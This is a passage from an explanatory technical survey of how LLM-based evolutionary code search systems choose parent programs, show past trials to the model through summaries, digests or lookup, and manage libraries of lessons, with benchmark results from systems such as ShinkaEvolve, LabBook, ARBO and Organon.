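Here *Fᵢ* is the program's score, *m* is the median score on the island, *Nᵢ* is the number of children the program already has, and λ sets how much the score counts. Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights gives the probabilities.

The first factor is always below 1 and equals one half for a program with the median score. Having one child halves a program's weight. Once the best program has one child, its weight is therefore below one half, and a program with the median score and no children is more likely to be the next parent, whatever the value of λ.

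In the worked example, suppose A has three children, E has one, and C and F have none. With λ = 10, the probabilities become 19.3 per cent for A, 32.9 for E, 32.6 for C and 15.2 for F. A, the best program, is now less likely to be the parent than C, which scores 0.20 lower. But if one of A's children scores higher than A, it starts with a high score and no children of its own, so the search can keep building on A's descendants.

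Lange and colleagues also offer a simpler rule, in which the probability of choosing the program ranked *r* is proportional to *r*^(−α). Setting α to 0 gives every program the same chance, and a very large α amounts to hill climbing, because the top-ranked program is almost always chosen.

ShinkaEvolve also tries to avoid running near-copies. Before evaluating a new program, the harness converts its editable code into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar text, and compares it with the embeddings of the other programs on the island. If the closest match scores above a threshold, such as 0.95 on a scale where 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction, a language model decides whether the new program is meaningfully different. If it isn't, the harness rejects it, which uses a model call but avoids an evaluation.

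The judge is there because similar code can behave quite differently. In Ning and colleagues' CIFAR-10 run, the successful trial 70 differed from the failed trial 60 only in its warm-up, so an embedding comparison might well have marked it as a copy.

In ablations on circle packing, rejecting programs based on their embeddings alone gave a large improvement over accepting everything, and adding the judge made only a marginal difference. Lange and colleagues report these results as curves and verbal descriptions, without final scores, so the size of each effect is hard to compare with other systems. The complete system beat AlphaEvolve's packing within 150 evaluations, though much simpler methods could match it in later tests.

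### An archive of agents

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) uses a database to improve coding agents. Each entry is an agent's code, including its tools and workflow, while the weights of the underlying language model stay fixed. In each round, the system picks an agent, has it edit a copy of its own code, and tests the new agent on programming tasks.

The archive has no cells and no minimum score. It admits any agent that runs and can still edit code, on the reasoning that a poor agent may contain a feature that becomes useful many rounds later. With so little filtering at the door, the choice of parent matters more. He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, gives the formula, on which ShinkaEvolve's weights are based:

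$$w = \frac{\sigma(10(s-0.5))}{1+c}, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

An agent's chance of being picked as a parent is proportional to a weight that rises with the share of tasks it solves and falls with the number of children it already has. Among agents with no children, one that solves half its tasks has a weight of 0.5 and one that solves a fifth has a weight of 0.047, so the better agent is about ten times as likely to be picked. After nine children, the better agent's weight falls to 0.05, nearly the same as that of the weaker agent if it still has none.

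Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults to repair, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. When Zhang and colleagues ran the system without an archive, always continuing from the latest working agent, the best score was 23.3 per cent. That run accepted each new working agent even if it scored worse than its parent, so the comparison doesn't show whether the archive would beat a system that kept only the best agent.

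An analysis of the public logs by He suggests that much of the agent's improvement came from selection. A model proposed most edits after reading about one of the agent's failures. Of the 145 edits that He could check, 12 repaired the failure that prompted them, compared with the 16.4 expected if the choice of failure had made no difference. On SWE-bench, a typical edit repaired about seven tasks and broke about six.

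He then simulated the search with edits that were neutral on average, some helpful and some harmful. With the archive and the same rule for choosing parents, the simulated runs reached a median best score of 51 per cent, against 50 in the real run. Without the archive, they reached 24 per cent, against 23. He took the spread of the edits' effects from the real runs, so the agreement is partly a result of that choice. The simulation shows that storing variants and favouring the good ones could account for the whole rise, but it doesn't rule out that better agents also made better edits.

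### Changing the rules during a run

All these systems choose parents using a rule that people wrote in advance. *Hyperagents* (2026), which extends the Darwin Gödel Machine, keeps a handwritten rule in its main experiments but reports early tests of letting the system improve that rule. Letting the system improve the rule is the main purpose of EvoX.

In EvoX, a strategy is code that picks the parent, the inspirations and the kind of change to request, which can be a small refinement, a redesign or a change of the model's choosing. The harness uses one strategy for a fixed number of trials. If the best score rises by less than a set threshold over those trials, a language model writes a new strategy. Its prompt contains earlier strategies and their results, and a description of the database that includes the spread of scores, the time since the last improvement and how often the same parents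 have been picked. The stored programs remain when the strategy changes.

EvoX scores each strategy by

$$J = \frac{(s_{\text{end}} - s_{\text{start}})\,\log(1+s_{\text{start}})}{\sqrt{W}}$$

where the two values of *s* are the best scores before and after the strategy's turn. The logarithm gives more credit for the same gain when the starting score is higher, because late gains are usually harder. It also has an odd consequence, since a strategy that lifts the score from zero earns nothing.

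Liu and colleagues gave EvoX and several open-source systems 100 trials on each task. On 172 competitive programming problems, EvoX had a median score of 75.5, and the best of the others had 56.2. The differences were much smaller on other tasks. On ordering database transactions, the scores were 4,347.8 and 4,329, and on circle packing, EvoX scored 2.636 against AlphaEvolve's published 2.635. Changing the strategy seems to help most when a task needs several kinds of solution, though EvoX's task-specific instructions for refining or redesigning a program may also have contributed.

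*LEVI* (Tanveer, 2026) focuses on the database's initial contents. Most systems start with one program, so the early entries are all close variants of it. LEVI first prompts a model for a series of deliberately different programs, showing it the earlier ones each time. It keeps even the low-scoring ones, because they mark regions that small edits to a good program might never reach.

LEVI then builds its cells around these programs. A regular grid becomes unmanageable as features are added. Five features with ten ranges each produce 100,000 cells. LEVI instead places a fixed number of centre points and assigns each program to the nearest one. In CodeEvolve's ablations, this version of MAP-Elites had the best mean score and needed the fewest samples.

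LEVI picks parents as in the worked example, but gives each parallel worker a different temperature, so some sample widely while others stay with the best programs. A small, cheap model makes about 90 per cent of the edits. Its near-copies usually land in occupied cells, and the database drops them unless they score higher. At intervals, LEVI gives a larger model the best programs from several distant groups of cells and prompts it to propose one that belongs to none of those groups.

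LEVI had the best score on six of seven computer-systems tasks and cost 3.3 to 6.7 times less than published runs of other systems. Those runs used more expensive models, so the saving comes from how LEVI divides work between models as well as from the database. In a more informative comparison, with the same model and budget for each system, LEVI passed every other system's final score on the transaction task within about 50 evaluations. This comparison still tests the whole design, including the varied starting programs, rather than the cells alone.

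Tanveer's results also cast doubt on one of the scores reported for EvoX. Liu and colleagues report that EvoX scored 30.52 on the processor-assignment task, well above the 26.26 of the best competing system. Tanveer lists EvoX at 26.26 on what appears to be the same task, which would tie it with that system.

### A persistent agent on each island

In most of these systems, every proposal comes from a fresh call to the model, with only a few stored programs in the prompt. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives each island an agent whose conversation continues throughout the run, so it can look back at its earlier edits and their results. When the conversation nears the context window's limit, the agent summarizes what it has tried and continues from the summary.

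The archive keeps the code of every submission, including failures, and each island has its own MAP-Elites grid. The three islands form a ring. An agent occasionally receives a list of strong programs from neighbouring islands, with one line for each, and decides whether to open any. It can also read any other program in the archive and continue from it. The harness still stores and sorts the programs but no longer picks the parent. Yuan and colleagues, in their work on notebooks, argue that a harness should not pick the parent at all.

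Between submissions, the agents can write and run their own experiments. Peng and colleagues tested the value of these experiments by removing them but keeping the conversation, the grids and the migration. One of their tasks was online bin packing, in which a program must place items in bins one at a time without knowing what comes next. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the full system used 3.42 per cent more bins than a theoretical minimum. The excess was 5.54 per cent without experiments and 5.74 per cent for OpenEvolve.

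Across three models and two tasks, the version without experiments never differed significantly from OpenEvolve, although its agents could remember the whole search and OpenEvolve's model could not. Each comparison had only five runs per system, so a modest benefit from memory could have gone undetected. Still, remembering past submissions made much less difference than being able to investigate why a program was wasting space. In one run, an agent found that 58 per cent of the waste came from bins with gaps too small for any item, and wrote a placement rule to avoid such gaps.

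The long conversation can also be expensive, because the harness resends it with every call. With DeepSeek, a bin-packing run cost $1.08, compared with $3.06 for OpenEvolve. But with GLM-5.3-Flash, which charges more for repeated text, the run cost $4.48, compared with $0.69 for OpenEvolve.

The shared archive helped on another task, in which the agents had to recover an equation for population growth from data. The equation contained a wave whose frequency was hard to find. Without experiments, one island tried frequencies by submitting one program after another and found the right value at its 107th submission. The other two islands then built on its programs. With experiments, the agents scanned the frequencies themselves, and every island had the equation by its second submission.

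## Choosing which past trials the model sees

A program database usually puts a parent and a few other programs into each prompt, and the rest of the run stays in storage. Li, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Scripted Search*, measured how much one such search left unused. A language model wrote reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated robot's behaviour while it learns, by revising earlier candidates that a tree search chose by score. Across seven tasks, 77 per cent of the 684 candidates neither beat the best score so far nor appeared in any later prompt. Each candidate was evaluated by training a controller from scratch, which took between 23 and 134 minutes on average for tasks of this kind.

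Many of those candidates probably had little to teach, but some may have been near misses like trial 60 in the CIFAR-10 run.

### Six options and their costs

Suppose a trial takes 3,000 tokens to show in full, with its code, reasoning and output, and 100 to summarize. The prompt has room for 32,000 tokens of history. After 100 trials, the full history is 300,000 tokens, so the harness has to choose what to include.

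| Option | What the model reads | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest trials | The last ten in full | Fixed | Everything earlier |
| Highest scorers | A few top programs in full | Fixed | Failures and near misses |
| Everything | Every trial in full | Grows by 3,000 tokens per trial | Nothing, until the window fills |
| Compaction | One running summary and the latest trials | Fixed, plus a call to write each summary | The details of older trials |
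| Folding | A digest of every trial, and a few in full | Grows by 100 tokens per trial, plus calls to write digests and choose trials | Details the model doesn't reopen |
| Lookup by the agent | Whatever it requests from the log | Several extra calls per trial | Whatever it doesn't think to request |

With folding, the digests of 100 trials take 10,000 tokens and leave room for seven full records. After 320 trials the digests alone fill the space, and the Parameter Golf run had 900. Compaction keeps the summary about the same size, so it never runs out of room, but each old trial gets a smaller share of the summary as the run goes on.

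Showing a model more of its past trials is not always better, even when they fit in its context window. The model may stay close to the attempts it sees, and some researchers discard the history for that reason.

### Folding and compaction in one harness

Published systems differ in their search rules, prompts and tools as well as their memory, so comparing their scores can't isolate the effect of memory. Tam and colleagues built one harness and changed one part of it at a time. In each trial, the model decides whether to refine the current solution, debug it or propose a new approach, and then writes the program.

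Three of their versions differ only in how they show the history. In the notation used earlier for Γ, with *a*₀ as the starting solution and *aᵢ* as the full record of trial *i*, they are

$$\Gamma_{\text{recent}} = (a_j, \dots, a_{t-1}), \qquad \Gamma_{\text{comp}} = m \oplus (a_r, \dots, a_{t-1}), \qquad \Gamma_{\text{fold}} = (\hat a_0, \dots, \hat a_{t-1}) \oplus (a_i)_{i \in U_t}$$

The sign ⊕ means that the harness places one text after the other. The first version, recency truncation, is the baseline. It shows as many of the latest trials as fit, starting from trial *j*, and the model can never see older trials again.

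In compaction, *m* is a running summary and trial *r* is the oldest one still shown in full. When the prompt reaches its limit, a model merges the older trials into *m*, which has fixed headings for the goal, the important details and the state of the work. After that, the model can't reopen those trials.

In folding, *âᵢ* is a digest of two to four sentences on what trial *i* attempted, how it turned out, the main error or bottleneck, and what had changed. Before writing any code, the model reads all the digests and selects a set of trials, *Uₜ*, to see in full. The harness adds their complete code, reasoning and terminal output in the model's order of priority until the space runs out. Under its instructions, the model should reopen a trial for the source or the exact error text, not for a conclusion already in the digest.

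The tests covered ten MLE-bench competitions, with 100 trials each, and 50 KernelBench problems, with 50 trials each. Every run began from the same deliberately weak solution. On MLE-bench, a score of 0 means the submission does nothing useful, and 100 means it reaches the gold-medal threshold. The KernelBench score is the average speed-up over the original PyTorch program. All three models come from OpenAI.

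| Test and model | Latest trials only | Compaction | Folding |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench, gpt-oss-120b | 70.5 | 71.6 | 76.1 |
| MLE-bench, gpt-6-luna | 86.1 | 86.4 | 89.7 |
| MLE-bench, gpt-6-sol | 93.2 | 91.6 | 94.7 |
| KernelBench, gpt-oss-120b | 1.17 | 1.16 | 1.29 |
| KernelBench, gpt-6-luna | 1.46 | 1.47 | 1.74 |
| KernelBench, gpt-6-sol | 2.16 | 2.20 | 2.34 |

Folding had the best score in all six settings and beat the baseline by an average of 8.6 per cent, with average gains of 4.6 per cent on MLE-bench and 12.6 per cent on KernelBench. Compaction gained 0.3 per cent on average and did worse than the baseline in two settings. Folding also beat all three methods that Tam and colleagues tested for managing lessons. The scores have no margins of error, so folding's consistency across settings is better evidence for it than any single difference.

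Folding may have done better because it showed the model more past trials. On average, its prompts contained 42.0 trials in 12,100 tokens, while the baseline's contained 6.2 in 18,400. Compaction's prompts were also about 12,100 tokens long, so a shorter prompt can't explain folding's advantage. These figures cover only the prompt for writing code, not the further calls folding needs to write each digest and choose which trials to reopen.

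### Early and late in a run

Early in a run, the way the harness showed past trials made no visible difference. Tam and colleagues measured how often a trial beat every earlier trial in its run. In the first tenth of each run, the rate was 35.4 per cent with folding, 36.3 per cent with compaction and 35.3 per cent with the baseline. A tenth of a run is at most ten trials, and the baseline could still show most of them in full.

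In the rest of the run, the rate of new best results was 12.0 per cent with folding, 10.2 per cent with the baseline and 9.7 per cent with compaction, so folding produced them about 18 per cent more often than the baseline.

But by then there was less to gain. Averaged over all the versions and models, the KernelBench speed-up rose by 65.2 per cent in the first half of the run and by another 7.4 per cent in the second. MLE-bench scores rose by 41.6 points and then by 2.9. The weak starting solution must account for some of the early gain, since almost any sensible program would improve on it. Someone who plans to run only ten trials can probably show the model just the latest ones and lose little. Folding was already ahead at the midpoint in five of the six settings, though, so its benefit wasn't confined to the second half.

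Folding doesn't remove the shortage of space either. Tam and colleagues built MLEvolver, which combines folding with a rule that deletes unused lessons, and ran it with gpt-6-luna under limits of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. It at least doubled the speed of 10 out of 50 KernelBench problems with the larger limit and 5 with the smaller. It also won medals in 14 of 22 competitions with the larger limit and 13 with the smaller, a difference too small to mean much.

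They also compared MLEvolver with AIDE's tree and OpenEvolve's program database, using gpt-6-sol and 100 trials each. On KernelBench's whole-network problems, MLEvolver reached an average speed-up of 2.99, against 1.85 for AIDE and 1.41 for OpenEvolve. On the 22 competitions, its score was only 1.4 per cent above AIDE's and 2.6 per cent above OpenEvolve's. Tam and colleagues suggest that GPU optimisations build on one another, which favours a single line of work with a good record of what it has tried. In a competition, the large gains come from trying different kinds of model, which a tree or a population does well. The three systems also differ in their search rules and lessons, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of folding.

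No test gave the model the digests without also letting it reopen trials, so folding's advantage could come from the wide overview, from access to the full records, or from both.

### LabBook's lookup procedure

Yuan and colleagues tested those two possibilities separately with LabBook, their system of a full log and a short notebook. Each trial has four steps:

1. The harness gives the model the task, the latest program with the evaluator's full output, the notebook, the best score so far and the number of the trial that first reached it.
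2. The model can make up to five requests to the log. It can ask for a list of all trial numbers and scores, the complete code of one trial, or the evaluator's complete output for one trial. A fourth command ends the search early.
3. In a single reply, the model writes a complete new program and a complete new version of the notebook.
4. The evaluator runs the program, and the harness appends the code and result to the log.

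The list in step 2 contains only numbers and scores, so the model relies on the notebook to choose which trials to open. Yuan and colleagues argue that a more elaborate search engine isn't needed within one run, where every trial has the same task and evaluator. The notebook also barely grew after 30 trials. Across 49 of the test problems, it averaged 4.8 kilobytes at that point and 4.9 after 50 trials.

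LabBook was compared with three other evolutionary systems, OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, on 49 open-ended computer-science problems. With the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, LabBook finished 6.13 points ahead of AdaEvolve, the best of the others, on a scale of 0 to 100, but it had spent more, $0.463 per problem against $0.348. A fairer comparison is the last checkpoint before either system had spent $0.35, where LabBook's lead was smaller, 39.6 to 37.6.

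The cost of lookup depends heavily on the model provider. Each request adds to the same prompt, so the model processes the earlier text again. DeepSeek charges one-fiftieth of the normal price for repeated text, and about two-thirds of LabBook's tokens were billed at that rate. Qwen 3.6 Flash had no discount for repeated text in these tests. A circle-packing run with LabBook cost $0.21 with DeepSeek and $0.82 with Qwen, while OpenEvolve's cost rose only from $0.28 to $0.40.

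### Removing the notebook or the lookup

For the ablation, Yuan and colleagues ran six versions on nine tasks for 30 trials each, using DeepSeek. They divided each score by the best that any version reached on the same task and averaged the results, so a version with the best score on every task would get 1.

| What the model could use | Average score | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Notebook and lookup (the full system) | 0.9982 | $0.140 |
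| Lookup, but no lasting notebook | 0.9789 | $0.143 |
| Every past trial in full | 0.9488 | $0.315 |
| Notebook and the highest-scoring trial in full | 0.9411 | $0.150 |
| Notebook, but no lookup | 0.9057 | $0.148 |
| No history (independent samples) | 0.8733 | $0.118 |

Looking up exact records mattered much more than keeping running notes. Removing the notebook lowered the average by 0.019, while removing lookup lowered it by 0.093. Lookup alone recovered about 85 per cent of the gap between independent samples and the full system, compared with about 26 per cent for the notebook alone.

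The version without lookup resembles compaction, since the model has a running summary and the latest trial but can't reopen older ones. Its poor result fits the small gain Tam and colleagues found for compaction, and suggests that a good part of folding's advantage comes from being able to reopen trials.

Two of the nine tasks account for nearly four-fifths of the total loss from removing lookup. On the Heilbronn problem, the full system scored 0.945 and the version without lookup scored about 0.633. On a delivery-routing task, the scores were 0.994 and 0.667. On the other seven tasks, the average loss is about 2.5 per cent without lookup and less than half a per cent without the notebook.

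On both of those tasks, the version without lookup did no better than independent samples, probably because LabBook's model writes a whole program every time and automatically sees only the latest one. After one bad trial, the model no longer sees the good program that came before it, and a notebook of a few kilobytes can't hold enough code to rebuild it.

Showing the best program every time keeps the model from losing it, but the version with the notebook and the highest-scoring trial still reached only 0.9411. On the delivery task, that version scored 0.794, compared with 0.909 for the version with lookup and no notebook. The model apparently benefits from choosing which trial to open, perhaps because it sometimes needs a failed program or the evaluator's comments on one.

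The version that showed the model everything cost more than twice as much as the full system and scored lower. It had all the information available to the others, so the extra text seems to have made the useful parts harder to find or use.

### Trial 77 and the code of trial 33

A longer run on the Heilbronn problem shows how the notebook and the log work together. The problem is to place 13 points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The evaluator scored each arrangement as a fraction of a reference value.

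In trial 5, the model tried a symmetrical arrangement, but the program crashed because it set limits for nine parameters instead of ten. The notebook recorded this as a "pure implementation bug, idea untested", along with the correction. The next program worked and raised the best score from 0.8827 to 0.8942.

Trial 33 reached 0.945243 by running several optimisation methods in sequence. None of the next 43 trials beat it. By trial 50, the notebook listed trial 33 as the version to build on. It also recorded that the latest programs to add more search methods had scored 0.857 because the extra methods used time that the original ones needed.

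In trial 77, the model requested the code of trial 33 and kept its sequence of methods. It added a stage that enlarges every triangle below a rising target size, and a basin-hopping stage that shifts the points at random and then improves the new arrangement. The score rose to 0.947325.

The gain was only 0.2 per cent, but it depended on code from 44 trials earlier, which the model would not have seen if the harness had shown only the latest few trials. Always showing the best program would also have included that code, so this case supports giving the model access to old code more than it supports letting the model choose which trials to see.

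The notebook could also have hindered the improvement at trial 77, which came partly from a version of basin hopping. At trial 50, the notebook had listed a global form of basin hopping among the methods ruled out. The two versions may have differed in important ways. Still, a one-line verdict in a summary can discourage a model from trying a method that failed only in one implementation, and the model needs the exact record to check what was tested.

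### Searching the whole history with ordinary tools

LabBook's model has four commands and five requests. Li and colleagues' own system, ARBO, gives an agent the entire history as files and lets it search them with shell commands and short scripts. The evaluator records every candidate's code, score, training curves and error messages in files the agent can't alter. The agent writes its diagnoses and plans in separate files. Before proposing new reward functions, the agent might check the scores, inspect how each term of the best reward changed during training, and read the error from a failed candidate.

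On ten tasks with simulated robot hands, ARBO's rewards led to an average success rate of 0.918, compared with 0.792 for the best of five other automated methods. All six methods used the same model and up to 128 candidates per task.

Li and colleagues then restricted the agent's access to the history in four ways, on one task each from robot walking, traffic lights, a power grid and robot hands. One version removed the agent's notes, and another removed the evaluator's records. In the other two, a program chose which records the agent saw. One picked records whose text resembled the current query. The other ranked records by how recent, important and relevant they were, using a rule from earlier work on simulated characters.

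Nearly every restriction made the search worse. On all four tasks, removing the evaluator's records hurt more than removing the notes, which agrees with the LabBook ablation on a very different kind of problem. Automatic selection was usually better than having no records but worse than letting the agent search the records itself. A similarity search can miss the record that explains a failure, because that record may belong to a candidate whose code looks nothing like the current one.

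The size of the effect is less clear. Li and colleagues report that their ablated versions lost 29.6 per cent of ARBO's gain on average, but that average includes three versions that tested other parts of the system. The average loss ranged from 6.0 per cent on traffic lights, where the controller gets feedback at every step, to 57.7 per cent on the power grid, where it gets very little.

This reading is expensive. ARBO used about 177,000 input tokens per candidate, while the other methods used between 3,400 and 19,200. The cost is easy to justify when each evaluation takes an hour on a GPU. When scoring a program takes only seconds, the money might be better spent on extra trials.

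Lookup also needs a capable model. When Li and colleagues replaced ARBO's model with one that does not reason before answering, the system gained almost nothing, and on most tasks it used its whole budget without finding a reward better than the reference.

### When a summary is enough

Compaction loses old trials only if the harness deletes them or gives the model no way to reach them. In *Forget Freely, Grep Later*, Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026) keep the running summary and add a plain-text log of everything the agent has read and written. The agent searches the log for exact words or patterns with a tool modelled on grep, a standard text-search command. They tested this on general agent tasks, not experiment loops, using a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, trained separately for each kind of memory.

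The benefit of the searchable log depended on what the agent needed to recall. On a task that asked for exact values from a long stream of records, the agent answered 97.4 per cent of the questions correctly with the log and 13.9 per cent with summaries alone. On another task, which asked mostly about causes and changes of state in an earlier agent's work, it scored 46.1 per cent with the log and 45.2 per cent with summaries alone. Summaries preserve that kind of information fairly well, so searching the log barely improved accuracy and more than doubled the number of tokens.

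An experiment loop needs both summaries and detailed records of past trials. A summary can show that shortening the warm-up helped, but a model needs the exact setting and the code around it to repeat the change.

On a task that required research into three questions at once, the searchable log helped only after the agent was trained. The trained agent scored 46.9 per cent with the log and 38.1 per cent with summaries alone. Before training, it scored 40.9 per cent with the log and 45.2 per cent with summaries alone. Yang and colleagues suggest that training improved how the agent timed and worded its searches. Most research harnesses use a model without such training, so adding a search tool doesn't guarantee that the model will use it well.

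### An agent that widened its own memory

In all these systems, a person decided how much of the history the model could reach. *Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a main agent that can change this during a run. The main agent directs workers, each of which writes one candidate program. Between batches, it can rewrite the harness's code, including the parts that choose parents and assemble each worker's instructions. It can't change the official evaluator or the limit of 100 candidates.

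On one programming-contest problem, the agent widened the workers' view of the history in three steps, each after it noticed duplicated work:

- Two branches of the search made the same edit independently. The agent began giving each worker its parent's report and a list of the edits already tried on that parent.
- Five of the next ten attempts then repeated one idea within a single line of descent, because the list did not cover earlier generations. The agent extended it to all of the parent's ancestors.
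- Four workers with different parents later pursued the same idea. The agent added a check for repeats across the entire run.

Each failure shows that when memory is organised by lineage, a worker can avoid its ancestors' mistakes but still repeat those made on other branches. Folding avoids this by listing every trial from all branches.

The best score rose from 3.67 million to 8.88 million over the run. But the agent changed many other things, including how large an edit a worker could make, and each task was run only once. Ahmed and colleagues therefore caution that an improvement after a change doesn't show that the change caused it.

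Workers running in parallel also missed each other's results. On a different problem, four of eight workers that started together made the same change, and it lowered the score all four times. Each had received only the history as it stood at the start. The agent then reduced the number of simultaneous workers to three and wrote each worker's instructions just before it began, so that later workers could see earlier results.

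Some of the agent's memory tools also failed without producing an error. One made a digest of recent attempts for workers by copying the first line of each report, but every report opened with the same routine statement, so the digest contained nothing useful. Another passed on a candidate's ID number instead of the parent's report. A third looked for topic labels in a format the workers weren't using, so the rule for finding unexplored topics ran on empty data. The agent found this fault when its selection log showed no topics for any candidate.

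## Turning trials into reusable lessons and ideas

A digest describes one trial. A lesson leaves out most of that description and offers advice for later trials, so it is more useful than a digest if it is right and more harmful if it is wrong. The conclusion against basin hopping in LabBook's notebook served as a lesson, and it may have been too broad.

### Writing and retrieving a lesson

Tam and colleagues included a library of lessons in their harness and tested several ways of managing it. In each trial, the library involves three calls to the language model:

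1. Before writing any code, the model reads a catalogue with the title, description and trigger of each lesson. It picks the ones that match the latest results, or none. Its instructions tell it not to pick a lesson again if recent trials have already followed the advice without success.
2. The harness puts the full text of the picked lessons into the prompt for writing code, which tells the model to treat them as mandatory.
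3. After the evaluator has run the program, the model can compare recent trials and write new lessons.

Each lesson follows a template. The example below is invented, using trials 60 and 70 of the CIFAR-10 run.

| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Shorten the warm-up after cutting training time |
| Description | A long warm-up can cost a shortened run its accuracy |
| Trigger | A faster run narrowly misses its accuracy requirement |
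| Root cause | Too much of the run used small steps |
| Change that worked | A shorter warm-up, with everything else the same |
| General rule | Reduce the warm-up share before restoring training time |
| Pattern to avoid | Cutting the run without adjusting its schedule |

The instructions forbid code and call for symbols instead of task-specific numbers. The lesson would therefore omit the change in warm-up from 10 to 5 per cent of the run, and a model that needed the setting would have to look it up in the log.

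Writing lessons this often makes the library grow quickly. An MLE-Bench run of 100 trials with gpt-oss-120b, the weakest of the three models tested, ended with 312 lessons.

### Deleting, merging and promoting lessons

Tam and colleagues compared three ways of managing the library. Deletion removes a lesson that the model hasn't picked for five trials in a row. Merging compares the embedding of each new lesson with those already stored, and if the closest match has a similarity of at least 0.8, a model rewrites the two lessons as one. Promotion moves a lesson out of the catalogue and makes it a standing rule that appears in every later prompt. A model nominates lessons for promotion, given how often each was picked and how often it was in use when a trial set a new best score. The harness rejects any nominee that was never in use in such a trial.

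An unmanaged library improved results by an average of 2.1 per cent over the same agent with no lessons. The table shows each method's further improvement as a percentage of the score with the unmanaged library.

| Test and model | Deletion | Promotion | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-Bench, gpt-oss-120b | 4.7 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| MLE-Bench, gpt-6-luna | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| MLE-Bench, gpt-6-sol | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
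| KernelBench, gpt-oss-120b | 6.8 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| KernelBench, gpt-6-luna | 5.5 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| KernelBench, gpt-6-sol | 4.6 | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| Average | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Deletion's lead comes almost entirely from KernelBench. On MLE-Bench, the three methods gained between 2.2 and 2.5 per cent on average. Without margins of error, that is effectively a tie. All 18 figures are positive, though, so managing the library in some way probably helps a little.

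With deletion, the library in the gpt-oss-120b runs ended at 31 lessons instead of 312. When the model wrote code, it saw the text of only the lessons it had picked, so the extra lessons can't have misled it at that step. They more likely made the first call harder, where the model has to find a few relevant entries in a long catalogue.

The evidence used to promote lessons is weak. In the first tenth of a run, more than a third of trials set a new best score regardless of how the harness used the history, so a lesson used early can easily coincide with an improvement it didn't cause.

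### How advice loses its conditions

Merging rewrites lessons and can lose detail, whereas deletion leaves the wording of the surviving lessons unchanged. In one KernelBench run, two lessons included an instruction to keep calculations in FP32, a 32-bit number format that the task required. The merged lesson replaced this with an instruction to meet the required "precision contract". It also omitted a note from one of the original lessons that the faster hardware units it discussed had not yet been tested.

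In a second case, merging lessons led to a repeated failure. In a competition to clean up scanned documents, the model had recorded that one nested expression needed another closing parenthesis. Three successive merges turned this into general advice to balance brackets and check the syntax before starting a long job. The error came back at trial 79. At trial 80, the model retrieved only the merged lesson, left the faulty expression unchanged, and failed with the same error.

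The instructions for merging explain much of this. They require the model to remove dataset names and file paths and to replace fixed values with symbols. This would make sense for a library that serves many tasks, but Tam and colleagues empty theirs before each new task, so the lessons lose detail and the harness never uses the added generality.

Promotion causes a different problem, because a promoted rule stays the same while the program changes. At trial 15 of a competition on tabular data, the harness promoted a rule about refining LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees. LightGBM levelled off at a score of 0.98696. At trial 30 the agent switched to a neural network, which set every later record and reached 0.99489. The LightGBM rule was still in each prompt, but it can't have done much damage, because the run kept improving.

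Deletion, by contrast, can remove a lesson that will apply again later. On one KernelBench problem, the condition for a promoted rule held at trial 10, no longer held at trial 20, and held again at trials 30 and 50. If that rule had been an ordinary lesson, subject to deletion, the model could well have deleted it before its condition held again.

One remedy is to store each lesson with the record of the experiment behind it, as the EEM system does in *Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Each lesson must state the finding, the conditions under which it holds, and what it implies for putting more resources into the idea. Before a resource-intensive experiment, the model retrieves the relevant lessons and records and judges whether they settle the question. If they don't, it designs a pilot experiment of at most two minutes to supply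 the missing evidence, and EEM adds the result to its library.

Wei and colleagues tested EEM on 25 machine-learning research topics, with a language model grading the work from 0 to 1. The full system averaged 0.674, compared with 0.649 with the records but not the lessons, 0.565 without pilots, and 0.506 with no stored history. The records alone gave about 85 per cent of the benefit of stored history. On the one topic run four times, scores ranged from about 0.68 to 0.77. Averaging over 25 topics reduces this variation, but the 0.025 gain from adding lessons is still small.

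### Stronger models and fewer lessons

Of the three models in the study by Tam and colleagues, the weaker ones picked more lessons from their libraries. The weakest, gpt-oss-120b, picked between 6.4 and 7.1 lessons per trial. The middle one, gpt-6-luna, picked 1.2 to 1.9, and the strongest, gpt-6-sol, picked 0.5 to 0.6.

They also picked different kinds of lesson. Tam and colleagues used fixed wording rules to separate lessons that suggest a way to raise the score from lessons that protect a working program, for example by avoiding a known crash. Suggestions for raising the score made up 53.1 per cent of the picks for gpt-oss-120b and 25.4 per cent for gpt-6-sol. A strong model's training probably covers the standard techniques, but it can't cover which library calls crash on a particular machine, so lessons about local failures may stay useful longer than general advice.

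Averaged over the three methods, managing lessons gave the weakest model a gain of 5.1 per cent, the middle one 1.9 per cent and the strongest 2.1 per cent. The strongest model gained slightly more than the middle one even though it read less than half as many lessons and had less room to improve on MLE-Bench, where it was already close to the gold-medal threshold.

Deletion must have left gpt-6-sol with a very small library. The model picked about one lesson every two trials, so only two or three older lessons can have been picked within any five trials, and the harness removes the rest. The library would then hold only those lessons and whatever the model had just written. Deletion still raised this model's KernelBench result by 4.6 per cent, which suggests that a strong model loses little without its older lessons. Three models from one company are not enough to establish a trend, and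 gpt-oss-120b differs from the other two in more than strength.

### Memories with several levels

Other systems sort what they have learned by how long it is likely to stay useful. *Camyla* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that designs neural networks for outlining organs and diseased tissue in medical images. After each trial, a model writes two or three sentences on what changed and why the result differed from the parent trial's. For each research proposal, the harness keeps a table of trials with their status, scores, notes and diagnoses. When work on a proposal ends, a model reduces the table to its main findings and merges them into a running account. The next proposal starts with this account and the best code so far.

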